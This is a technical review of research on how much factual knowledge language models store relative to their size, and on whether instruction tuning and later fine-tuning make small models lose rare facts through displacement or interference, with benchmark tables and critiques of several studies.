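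Real facts also overlap, but models save little room as a result. Once a model has learned each company's registration number, learning which company has a given number adds no information, yet it took as much room as learning equally many unrelated facts. So did learning the difference in longitude between two companies when the model was also learning both longitudes. The models saved room only when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type. The number of bits in a fact is therefore the minimum storage it needs, and a model may use several times as much.

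The biographies are a better guide than random strings to how much factual knowledge fits in a small model, because they present facts in sentences that a model can later use to answer questions. They suggest 1 to 2 bits per parameter for facts that appear hundreds of times. The figure for rare facts in ordinary web text is probably far lower, though nobody has measured it directly.

### Knowledge and size in released models

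Researchers can test how knowledge of obscure facts grows with model size, though they cannot count all the facts in a released model. Li built Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a benchmark of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, to test this. Most questions come from Wikidata, records of computer science researchers, or a language model, which wrote the easier ones. Li excluded questions whose answers follow from a rule or a calculation, so a model must either have stored the answer or guess.

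A question's tier depends on the smallest of six models that answers it correctly. The first tier holds questions that Qwen 2.5 0.5B gets right, the second holds those that it misses but Qwen 2.5 7B gets right, and so on up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six can answer. The capital of Norway is in the first tier, the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third, the founding year of Eliot, Maine, in the fifth, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the seventh. Li dropped questions that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed, because they were usually ambiguous.

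A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li calibrated the benchmark on 93 open models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The scores fit this line, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ *N*

The line predicts a score of 24 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model and 40 percent for a 10-billion-parameter model, so each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. Size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. To check the fit, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and a 90 percent prediction interval extends a little more than threefold in each direction. Several small Qwen models scored like models only 30 to 40 percent of their size, so size is a rough guide to any one small model's score.

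A logarithmic relationship can be consistent with experiments in which capacity grows in direct proportion to size because, according to Li, facts become much more numerous as they become rarer, while every tier has the same number of questions. A model ten times larger may therefore hold ten times as many facts but answer the questions in only one or two more tiers. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, answered 98 percent of the questions in each of the first two tiers, 64 percent in the third, 36 percent in the fourth and 15 percent in the fifth.

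The benchmark also shows that some facts about a well-known subject can be rare. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models correctly answered 73 percent of questions about names but only 47 percent of those about founding years. For subjects with articles in five languages or fewer, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Li suggests that texts about a famous bridge constantly repeat its name but rarely mention when it opened.

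Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters to process each token. Among these models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that such models stored nearly as much knowledge per parameter as ordinary ones, so a mixture-of-experts model may hold considerably more facts than an ordinary model that runs at the same speed.

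### Facts and the Densing Law

Under the Densing Law, the model size needed for a given benchmark score halves every three and a half months. If this held for obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would rise as much in that time as they would from doubling the model's size. Doubling adds about 4.5 points in the models Li used for this test, so scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month.

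Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For example, Gemma 2 27B scored 42.8 percent, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5 and Gemma 4 31B scored 47.0, a gain of about 4 points over two generations and a slight increase in size.

Li repeated the calculation for standard benchmarks, using scores that developers had published:

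| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge and reasoning | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond for models of a given size rose about 24 points in a year. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, so it is weak support on its own, but it agrees with the result from Li's benchmark. A developer can now build a small model that reasons much better than an older one of the same size but recalls hardly any additional obscure facts.

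Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) tried to overturn the result on an earlier version of the data in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, an outside check posted on the forum LessWrong. They allowed for differences between developers and model families, removed the models that define the tiers, and changed the scoring, but the trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of facts, so the result limits the law's scope but doesn't refute it. They also doubt the law's original evidence, partly because smaller models may have improved just from being trained for much longer.

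Recall may still be improving slightly, since the upper end of Li's 95 percent confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, about what a model would gain from growing 1.8 times larger. The models may also have room for more facts. Recall could have stayed flat because developers added more mathematics and code to their training data without repeating rare facts more often.

### Doubts about the benchmark

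In the first version of the benchmark, Li took off a point for each wrong answer, which could give a model a negative score on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more often when they don't know, and so made the line of score against size too shallow. Li used this line to estimate the sizes of closed models, so the estimates for the best ones were far too high. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard ones. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

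Li accepted the criticism and replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. The revised version does not penalize wrong answers and leaves out 89 defective questions. The figures of 91 percent and 15.9 points come from this version and depend on its scoring. With a one-point penalty and no floor at zero, a tenfold increase in size would add 29.5 points. The general pattern is more reliable than any particular number: larger models know more obscure facts, but newer models do not know more of them than older models of the same size.

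Li's explanation of the pattern is less certain. Li divides a model's parameters into three shares, for facts, for procedures such as reasoning, and for language, and argues that better training makes the shares for procedures and language more efficient but cannot compress the share for facts. Li assumed this division and did not measure any of the shares. Allen-Zhu and Li's work suggests that they may be hard to measure. They found that models without the layers usually thought to hold facts could store just as much if trained for long enough. They also mention that removing only the last layer of a model near its storage capacity can destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. Facts seem to be spread through the network, and the same weights may well serve reasoning and language too.

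The choice of models is the biggest limitation for studying the effects of tuning. Li tested them with chat-style prompts, mostly through online services, and most appear to be tuned versions. Their scores reflect what tuned models answer, which may be less than their weights store, particularly because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If tuning made every model lose a similar share of its rare facts, the whole line would be lower, but there would be no sign of the loss in the data.

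Tuning can also shift a score a lot. Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B scored like models of roughly 245 to 295 billion parameters. Nemotron 70B, which Nvidia made by tuning Llama 3.1 70B further, scored like one of about 490 billion, although it is no larger. Li's calibration left out some models that refused too often or that post-training had degraded, and those are the models most likely to show a loss of facts.

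## The argument that behavior and rare facts compete for capacity

Because tuning adds no parameters, new behavior may have to take room from something else. Li's division of parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language implies a competition of this kind, since a larger share for procedures leaves less for facts. Applied to rare facts in small models, the argument has four premises:

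1. A model of a given size can store only a limited amount of information.
2. A small model has reached that limit when tuning begins.
3. Tuning for behavior writes a substantial amount of new information into the weights.
4. New information pushes out the most weakly stored facts first.

If all four premises are true, tuning must make a small model lose some of its rare facts, and the only remedy is to teach it less. If any premise is false, tuning may still cause such losses, but a better training method might prevent them.

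Of the argument's four premises, only the limit on storage is certain. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits, and the best models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 1-billion-parameter model can store about 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes.

### Whether a small model is full before tuning

Pretraining text contains far more information than a small model can hold, so one might expect pretraining to fill the model's capacity. The best evidence comes from experiments on how models divide their capacity among different kinds of data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained open Pythia models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies are the only data, the number a model learns rises in proportion to its size. In the mixture,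 the researchers found thresholds in both model size and the biographies' share of the text, below which models learned almost none of the biographies. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25 percent of its training tokens, and began to learn them only above 30 percent. A 410-million-parameter model given 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at a 30 percent share and 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent. The same kind of threshold appeared for a skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

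Longer training made almost no difference below the threshold. With biographies at 20 percent of the tokens, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after it had processed each biography about 3,000 times. A shortage of total capacity does not explain this. The biographies follow Allen-Zhu and Li's format, and if each contains about 47 bits, the whole set contains 15 million bits, while the model could hold 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

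Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone filling a knapsack with the items that have the most value for their size, where value is the reduction in training loss. Storing one bit of a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to *f*, the frequency of the fact in the training text. Storing one more bit about the general patterns of web text also reduces the loss, by an amount that shrinks as the model grows. If a model with capacity *M* has a loss on web text of *C* + *A* × *M*^(−*α*), where *A*, *C* and *α* are constants, an extra bit reduces that loss by *αA* × *M*^(−*α*−1). A fact is therefore worth storing only if *f* is above a threshold proportional to 1/*M*^(*α*+1).

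The exponent predicted from the loss on web text was 1.28, and a test with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency gave 1.15. At these values, a fact must be 14 to 19 times as frequent for a model one-tenth the size to learn it. For real facts, the popularity a subject needed for reliable answers on PopQA also generally fell with model size along a power law in base models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though the slope differed between families.

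Fine-tuning can't remove facts that fall well below a small model's threshold for storing them, because the model never encoded them. Under the capacity argument, the facts at risk are those just above that threshold, which the model stored but which were barely worth the capacity they took up.

However, the experiments do not show that a released small model has used all its capacity. The theory describes the best possible model of a given capacity, and real training falls short of that. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached only about half their capacity with 100 exposures to each fact, so a small model that saw most of its facts less often may have considerable unused capacity. One of Gu and colleagues' results also suggests that a small model can fairly easily store more facts. A 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies learned about 40 percent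 of them once the researchers discarded nearly half the set, so that the rest appeared more often. Its average score on five standard tests fell by less than 2 percent.

The theory also does not carry over directly to tuning. If the tuning data contain no pretraining text, storing the old facts does not reduce the loss, and the best possible model for the new data would keep none of them. Real tuned models keep most of the old facts because tuning is short and starts from weights that already store them. What they lose therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the available capacity.

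### How much information tuning adds

A rough calculation shows that the amount of information a model must store during fine-tuning depends heavily on the kind of tuning. A preference label records which of two answers is better, so it carries at most one bit. *LoRA Without Regret*, a fine-tuning study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a way to estimate the limit when the model must reproduce answers. The total loss during a first pass through a dataset is the number of bits needed to encode the dataset with the model's help, so it is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize it. Language datasets usually come to about 1 bit per token.

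Thinking Machines estimate that a model gains about 1 bit of information from each attempt in reinforcement learning. The model may write thousands of tokens, but the only outside information it gets is the reward at the end. The table applies these estimates to a 1-billion-parameter model. The two reinforcement learning examples are Thinking Machines' own run of 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, and the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model.

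| Training data | Assumption | Bits | Share of 2 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of 300,000 preference pairs | 1 bit per label | 300,000 | 0.015% |
| 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems | 1 bit per attempt | 320,000 | 0.016% |
| 5.3 million attempts, as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 bit per attempt | 5.3 million | 0.27% |
| 940,000 answers of 300 tokens, memorized whole | 1 bit per token | 282 million | 14% |

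These figures are illustrative. If a real small model holds 1 bit per parameter instead of 2, every share doubles. The figure for preference pairs may be too low because it covers only the labels. DPO also changes the probabilities of the words in both answers, so the weights can pick up information from the text. The 14 percent figure is too high because it assumes that the model learns every answer word for word. Developers usually make only a few passes through an instruction set, and memorization on that scale takes many more. Much of the loss also comes from arbitrary choices of wording, which a model still fails to predict after tuning.

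Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model absorbs that helps it with new examples. They add up the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

excess description length = (sum of losses on first exposure) − *n* × (average loss on new examples after training)

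Suppose the 940,000 answers take an average of 1.00 bit per token to encode on the first pass, and new answers take 0.95 bits per token after tuning. The model has then absorbed 0.05 bits per token × 282 million tokens, or about 14 million bits, which is 0.7 percent of its capacity instead of 14 percent. The 0.95 is made up, but the example shows how a long dataset can add little information to a model. If the labels are random, the measure is zero on average, because memorizing them does not help predict new ones. The measure therefore excludes details that the model memorizes but cannot generalize from, so the storage used may be higher.

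Behavior probably takes little capacity to store because the base model can already produce most of it. Pretraining text includes polite replies, step-by-step solutions and refusals, so tuning mainly has to make the right one likely. Picking one of 1,024 ways of responding that a model has already learned takes 10 bits. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to tasks including arithmetic, science questions and instruction following, and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

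Experiments that restrict the number of trainable parameters also suggest that changing a model's behavior can take little capacity. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes). Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used the smallest standard LoRA update to recover 73 to 90 percent of a full fine-tune's performance on reasoning tests in a 32-billion-parameter model. Some behavior changes need no training. According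 to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning.

Small models need somewhat larger updates. On six mathematics tests, Morris and colleagues found that training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, while training 16 gave a 3-billion-parameter model less than a third. Training 252 parameters gave the smaller model four-fifths of the improvement, and at 16 bits each, those parameters hold about 4,000 bits.

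Supervised fine-tuning needs more parameters. With 13, it brought the 7-billion-parameter model to only 83 percent on GSM8K, and it worked best with at least a million. Even a million 16-bit parameters hold at most 16 million bits, or 0.8 percent of the capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model. These experiments mostly concern mathematics, and many began with models that were already instruction-tuned, so they do not measure all the capacity needed to turn a base model into an assistant. Thinking Machines found that in one pass through a broad instruction dataset, the smaller LoRA updates kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. Such a dataset evidently contains more than a few thousand bits of learnable information, though some of it is factual rather than behavioral.

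The premise that behavior takes up much storage looks weak for training on preference labels and for reinforcement learning. It is more plausible for instruction tuning, mainly when the answers contain facts the model does not already know.

### Displacement and interference

The capacity argument holds only if fine-tuning causes displacement, in which a model loses an old fact because it doesn't have room to store both that fact and the new content. A model with plenty of room left can still lose facts through interference, in which training changes the weights those facts depended on.

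Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe how interference could work. They treat a model's factual memory as a set of links between subjects and answers. Inside the model, a subject such as Milan is a list of numbers, or vector, and similar subjects have similar vectors. The model gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Training it on a new fact, for example that the invented city Bergadena is in Greece, also changes the scores for Milan. To a first approximation, the change in the score of an answer *y* is

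*η* × (similarity of *y* to the direction in which training moves the new answer) × (overlap between the two subjects' vectors)

where *η* is the learning rate, the size of each training step. If the two vectors do not overlap, Milan is unaffected. If they do, "Greece" gains on "Italy", and after enough new facts of this kind it may overtake it. The model has then forgotten where Milan is, even though it had room for both cities.

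The researchers also derive how the chance of forgetting a fact depends on its strength. It falls as this ratio rises:

*m* / (*η* × √(*S*/*d*))

Here *m* is the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, *S* is the total squared overlap between the new subjects and the old one, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the vectors. A fact the model learned from only a few documents tends to have a small margin, so it is among the first the model loses.

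Interference, like displacement, therefore predicts that rare facts will be lost first. Badhe and colleagues give a related reason to expect this. They cite theoretical work in which frequent patterns take the clearest directions in the model's vectors, while rare patterns share the remaining directions and overlap more. A finding that tuning hurts rare facts most would fit either mechanism.

Displacement and interference also both predict more loss in smaller models. Under displacement, 282 million bits are 14 percent of the capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model but only 1.4 percent for a model ten times as large. Under interference, smaller models usually have fewer dimensions, which makes *S*/*d* larger. Halving *d* with everything else fixed increases the disturbance by about 41 percent. Greater loss in smaller models is therefore not evidence that they have run out of capacity.

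Competition for capacity and interference can blend in practice, because storing more facts in the same number of dimensions makes the facts overlap more. The two differ in whether the same number of weights, set differently, could hold both the old facts and the new behavior. If so, the loss was interference, and the training method caused it.

### Predictions that separate the two

| Question | If facts are displaced | If facts suffer interference |
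|---|---|---|
| What does the loss grow with? | The amount of new information stored | How far tuning shifts the weights and outputs on which the facts depend |
| Does the kind of new content matter? | Only through the number of bits it takes | Yes, content that overlaps with old facts does more damage |
| When does the loss begin? | When free storage runs out | As soon as training disturbs the facts |
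| Can one model of the same size hold both behavior and facts? | Not if it was already full | Yes, with a suitable training method |
| Does brief retraining restore facts it does not mention? | No | Often |

#### Information against movement

Kaplan and colleagues tested the effects of amount and overlap separately in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They taught it the countries of up to a million invented places. Half of their datasets used names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and half used random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact with both kinds of name. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on old facts it had reliably known fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points. In another test, with 10,000 places, the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and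 2.1 as the researchers made the names less realistic.

The result also counts against a third explanation, that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer without knowing, because the random identifiers were just as unfamiliar as the realistic names.

Kaplan and colleagues take the small loss with random identifiers as evidence against a capacity limit, which goes a little too far. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts contain at most 8 million bits, or about 0.3 percent of the 3 billion that a model of this size could hold. Even a full model would have had to lose very little to store them. The 39-point loss with realistic names is better evidence against a capacity limit, because the answers contained the same number of bits, and displacing so little information could hardly remove such a large share of well-known facts.

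How far the weights move is also too crude a measure of damage to old facts. Adding a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the weights left the loss near 10 points, unless the penalty was strong enough to hold back learning of the new facts. What mattered was how much the weights' computations changed. The model's internal vectors for old places shifted by about 11 percent when it learned realistic names, compared with 5 percent when it learned random identifiers. In Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter experiment, the trained parameters fed into fixed matrices that adjusted weights in every layer, so a small amount of information can move many weights. A large movement may do no harm to old facts if it doesn't change the connections those facts depend on.

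#### The kind of new content

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, trained base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until they could recall all of them, then trained them on something else. Training on more facts usually caused the most forgetting. When the original facts came from PopQA, average accuracy on them fell to 47 percent after training on other sets of facts and to 58 percent after training on chat, code or mathematics. For random pairs of character strings, which are unrelated to anything else the model has learned, the averages were 14 and 39 percent.

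Results vary between datasets in ways that are hard to explain by the amount of information in each. The model kept 92 percent of its PopQA facts after training on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 19 percent after training on GSM8K, a set of easier, school-level problems. For displacement to explain this, GSM8K would have to take up far more capacity than MATH.

Adding more text to the training data sometimes reduced the loss. Chen and colleagues mixed random word sequences into the first stage of training and general text into the second, each in twice the quantity of the main data. Retention of the random pairs after further training on facts rose from 14 to 53 percent. If storage were the constraint, the extra text should have lowered retention. Mixing the random word sequences into only the second stage did lower it, to 2 percent, so the timing and type of the extra text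 matter more than its volume. The models had just learned these facts in fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may be more firmly embedded.

#### Holding both at the same size

Kaplan and colleagues found a training method that taught a model new facts with little loss of old ones, without adding parameters. This is evidence against displacement, at least for the facts they tested, because no training method could avoid the loss if the model lacked room for both. The method, self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. Ordinary training on 8,000 new facts lowered accuracy on old ones by about 15 points. Self-distillation lowered it by about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many of the new facts.

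They then tried self-distillation on 15,000 instruction-and-answer examples from Alpaca. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model answered 82.0 percent of held-out factual questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.5 percent after ordinary instruction tuning but rose to 85.2 percent after self-distillation, probably because the model also learned to answer in the expected form. Evaluators preferred the self-distilled model's replies slightly more often, 52.3 percent of the time compared with 50.5. A model of this size can evidently learn this much behavior without losing those facts. It is less clear whether it can also keep its rarest facts, since the main experiments deliberately used facts the model knew well. Merging is another way to test capacity, since it too adds no parameters.

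#### Recovery without relearning

A model can recover a displaced fact only by learning it again, whereas a fact lost to interference may come back when training on other old facts undoes the interference. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports this kind of recovery even when the model trained only on new facts.

Chen and colleagues came close to testing this with replay, which mixes some of the old data into later training. When they replayed 10 percent of the old facts alongside chat, code or mathematics, accuracy on the full set was 84 percent, compared with 40 percent without replay. If replay had helped only with the repeated facts, accuracy could not have risen above about 46 percent, so most of the improvement was on facts that were not repeated. Replay helped much less when the later training consisted of new facts, with accuracy staying below 60 percent.

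The replay happened during the later training, so it may have prevented the losses rather than reversed them. A cleaner test would be to tune a small model first, identify the rare facts it no longer recalls, retrain it briefly on a different set of old facts, and then check whether it recalls the missing ones.

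## What instruction-tuned models recall compared with their base versions

Zhou and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that instruction tuning changes a model's behavior more than its knowledge. Khalil and Mourad cite this view as background, but in their results Gemma 3 12B gave the right area for fewer than half as many places after tuning as before. Both can be true, since a model may stop giving a fact that it still stores. Across the models researchers have compared, the drop in correct answers after tuning ranges from no measurable loss to more than half. Few of these comparisons separate obscure facts from well-known ones.

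### Losses on areas and other exact facts

Khalil and Mourad asked four base models and their tuned versions for the areas of the same 100 places. The table shows how often each version's most frequent answer was right, along with the sampling ceilings. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base, unfinished sentences | Tuned, unfinished sentences | Tuned, chat | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
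|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 32 | 37 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 58 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 66 | 63 | 90 | 87 |

The paper labels the tuned models' ceilings as chat results in its table but as unfinished-sentence results in its text. Scores in the two formats are close, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

With 100 places, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 6 or 7 points, assuming their answers are independent. The losses of 30 and 40 points in the Gemma 3 models are far too large to be due to chance. The losses of 8 points in Gemma 2 27B and 5 in Mistral Nemo could be due to chance, but in all four pairs the base version did at least as well as the tuned one, both on the questions about area and on a second set about seating capacity.

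Size does not explain why some pairs lost more than others. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the same size and come from the same developer, and Mistral Nemo is about the size of Gemma 3 12B, yet in each comparison one model lost a lot and the other lost little. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the loss depends on how the developer tuned each model. That seems right, but with four pairs they can't tell which part of the tuning was responsible.

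They also ran their complete contest system on each pair, which gave the tuned versions a better chance. Each prompt gives several finished examples, such as the area of Lake Victoria, and then the unfinished sentence. The system draws at least 64 samples per question and keeps the answers that recur. The contest covers six kinds of fact, and scores run from 0 to 1. Some questions have no answer, such as where a living person died, and a model gets full marks on these for leaving the answer blank. Replacing the base weights with the tuned ones lowered the overall score by 0.085 for each Gemma 3 model and 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and made no difference for Gemma 2 27B.

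Areas make up about a fifth of the contest questions, so a 40-point loss on areas would by itself lower the overall score by 0.084. That is nearly the whole drop in Gemma 3 12B's overall score. The overall scores don't show whether tuning, on balance, did not reduce its recall of the other five kinds of fact, or whether the worked examples and additional samples recovered some of the areas.

Khalil and Mourad do give separate scores for Gemma 3 27B, but for a comparison that changes the prompt as well as the weights. It sets the base version with unfinished sentences against their best chat system for the tuned version:

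| Kind of fact | Base | Tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.958 | 0.946 | 1% |
| Exchanges that list a company | 0.872 | 0.784 | 10% |
| City where a person died | 0.570 | 0.480 | 16% |
| Winners of an award | 0.338 | 0.271 | 20% |
| Area | 0.820 | 0.617 | 25% |
| Seating capacity | 0.316 | 0.160 | 49% |
| All questions | 0.684 | 0.568 | 17% |

The tuned version still recalls which countries border each other, which many documents mention, but it scores only half as well as the base version on seating capacities, which few documents mention. This is consistent with tuning hurting rare facts most, but the contest also scores these kinds of fact differently. An area or capacity must be within 5 percent of the reference figure, whereas a partly correct list of neighboring countries earns partial credit, and the score for cities of death depends partly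 on whether the model identifies people who are still alive. The overall gap is 0.116, compared with 0.085 when only the weights change, so about a quarter of it comes from the prompt and other parts of the chat system.

### Whether the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot the areas

Khalil and Mourad argue that the tuned models lost recall in two ways. The ceiling fell steeply in the Gemma 3 models, which they take to mean that these models had lost the right answers. The ceiling held in the other two models, so they conclude that the tuned versions still produced the right answer but chose it less often.

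The evidence for two kinds of loss is weak. The most frequent answer and the ceiling come from the same samples, and both scores fall when the right answer becomes less likely. A small drop in that likelihood would change the most frequent answer for a few places and hardly affect the ceiling, while a large drop would sharply reduce both scores. The Gemma 3 models may therefore have suffered the same kind of loss as the others, but more of it. The researchers also say the base version's facts became extremely rare in the tuned version's output, which fits the data better than saying the model forgot them.

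Less varied answers may explain part of the fall in the ceilings, but not why the most frequent answers are wrong. A model that gives a wrong figure may still retain some information about the right one. For example, a tuned model that remembers only roughly how large Lake Vygozero is would fail this test, because an answer of 1,100 square kilometres, which is 12 percent too low, scores no better than an answer of 10. Nearby numbers are also likely alternatives to the right one, so even a small change to the model may be enough to change its answer. Losses on numbers may therefore overstate losses on names.

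Formatting could also account for some of the gap. Some replies contain no number that the scoring program can read, and a correct area in square miles would count as wrong. AKBC corrected the units of some reference areas in May 2026, which suggests that unit errors are easy to make. Khalil and Mourad do not report how many wrong answers were due to formatting or units. The finished examples in their complete system show the model which unit to use, so unit errors are more likely to have affected the 100-place test.

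An instruction-tuned model can still recall areas well. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, entered the same contest with a tuned Mistral model of about 24 billion parameters, which they prompted to reason step by step. It scored 0.77 on areas, much closer to the base version of Gemma 3 27B (0.82) than to the tuned version (0.617). They did not test their model's base version, so it may still have lost some recall in tuning. Reasoning might also help the tuned Gemma recover some of the areas it missed, but in Khalil and Mourad's tests, models trained specifically to reason did no better than ordinary tuned models.

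Gemma 3's instruction-tuned version recalls fewer areas than its base version, but the results don't show that the missing areas are gone from the weights. Running the passage-completion test from Google Research on both versions would be a good way to check whether they are.

### Gains and losses on broader tests

Harmon and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on questions from 12 public benchmarks, which cover much more than areas and seating capacities. The pairs were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four sizes of its programming-oriented variant Qwen 2.5 Coder, and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted lost and gained answers separately and corrected both counts for guessing. The table gives the results for the five general-purpose pairs, as percentages of the questions in each group.

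| Model | Lost, all groups | Gained, all groups | Lost, science and technology | Lost, "knowledge" | Lost, "culture" | Gained, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 11.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 23.4 | 14.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 5.9 | 20.6 | 25.3 | 19.3 |

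Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting as low to moderate. All five models gained more correct answers than they lost, so their average scores alone would suggest no forgetting. But the 3-billion-parameter model lost correct answers to 8.5 percent of the questions, or about a sixth of those it had known. The 32-billion-parameter model lost about a tenth of those it had known.

The high figures for "knowledge" and "culture" may not show lost facts, because most of the questions in these groups don't test factual recall. "Knowledge" includes counting the objects in a list and answering questions about short stories supplied in the prompt, along with two sets of general-knowledge questions from MMLU. "Culture" consists of judging statements about sport and recommending films. Harmon and colleagues grouped benchmarks partly by how similar their patterns of forgetting were, so a high loss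 in one group may reflect the format of its questions.

The science and technology group, made up mostly of MMLU subjects, depends more directly on learned facts. Losses in this group were 4 to 7 percent of the questions, and gains were 10 to 15 percent. Some of those gains have little to do with knowledge, because the tuned versions generated reasoning before answering the MMLU questions and the base versions did not. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better use of knowledge already in the models.

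Some of the losses are random variation, since each model sampled its answers at random and might answer differently on a second attempt. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, largely unchanged, so its results give an idea of how large this variation is. By their measure, the model lost 1.3 percent of the questions and gained 1.4 percent. Chance would probably cause more changes in a weaker model, but it is unlikely to explain all of an 8 percent loss.

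These results are reassuring about commonly taught material but, like MMLU scores in general, much less informative about rare facts.

### Tuning a model a second time

Businesses often train a model further on their own material after its developer has tuned it. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured what models lose in the process. They took seven tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 4 to 80 billion parameters, and tuned each again for legal or medical work. Instruction tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them general. DPO used 126,000 pairs of answers, 60 percent of them general. They then tested each model on 28 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, behavior and instruction following, and reported the percentage change from its score before the second round of tuning.

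Instruction tuning lowered scores the most. In the legal experiments, scores on the knowledge and skills tests fell by 11.3 percent for the Gemma models and 4.3 percent for the Llama models, while the Qwen models held steady. DPO largely preserved these scores, and using it after instruction tuning restored some of the lost mathematics performance.

DPO still did less damage than instruction tuning when Thede and colleagues matched the number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Averaged over all the abilities tested, the loss was between 2 and 3 percent from DPO and 12.7 percent from instruction tuning. In the earlier comparison, DPO's advantage could have come from its data or its gentler settings, which included a learning rate only a fifth as high. The researchers suggest that DPO does less damage because its loss function includes a reference to the starting model.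 They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and found an average loss of about 4 percent.

Little of this is direct evidence about factual recall. The knowledge and skills group combines PopQA and a harder version of MMLU with two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, and most of the decline came from mathematics and programming. If all six count equally, a 20 percent fall on PopQA would lower the group's score by only 3.3 percent, so a serious loss of obscure facts could easily go unnoticed.

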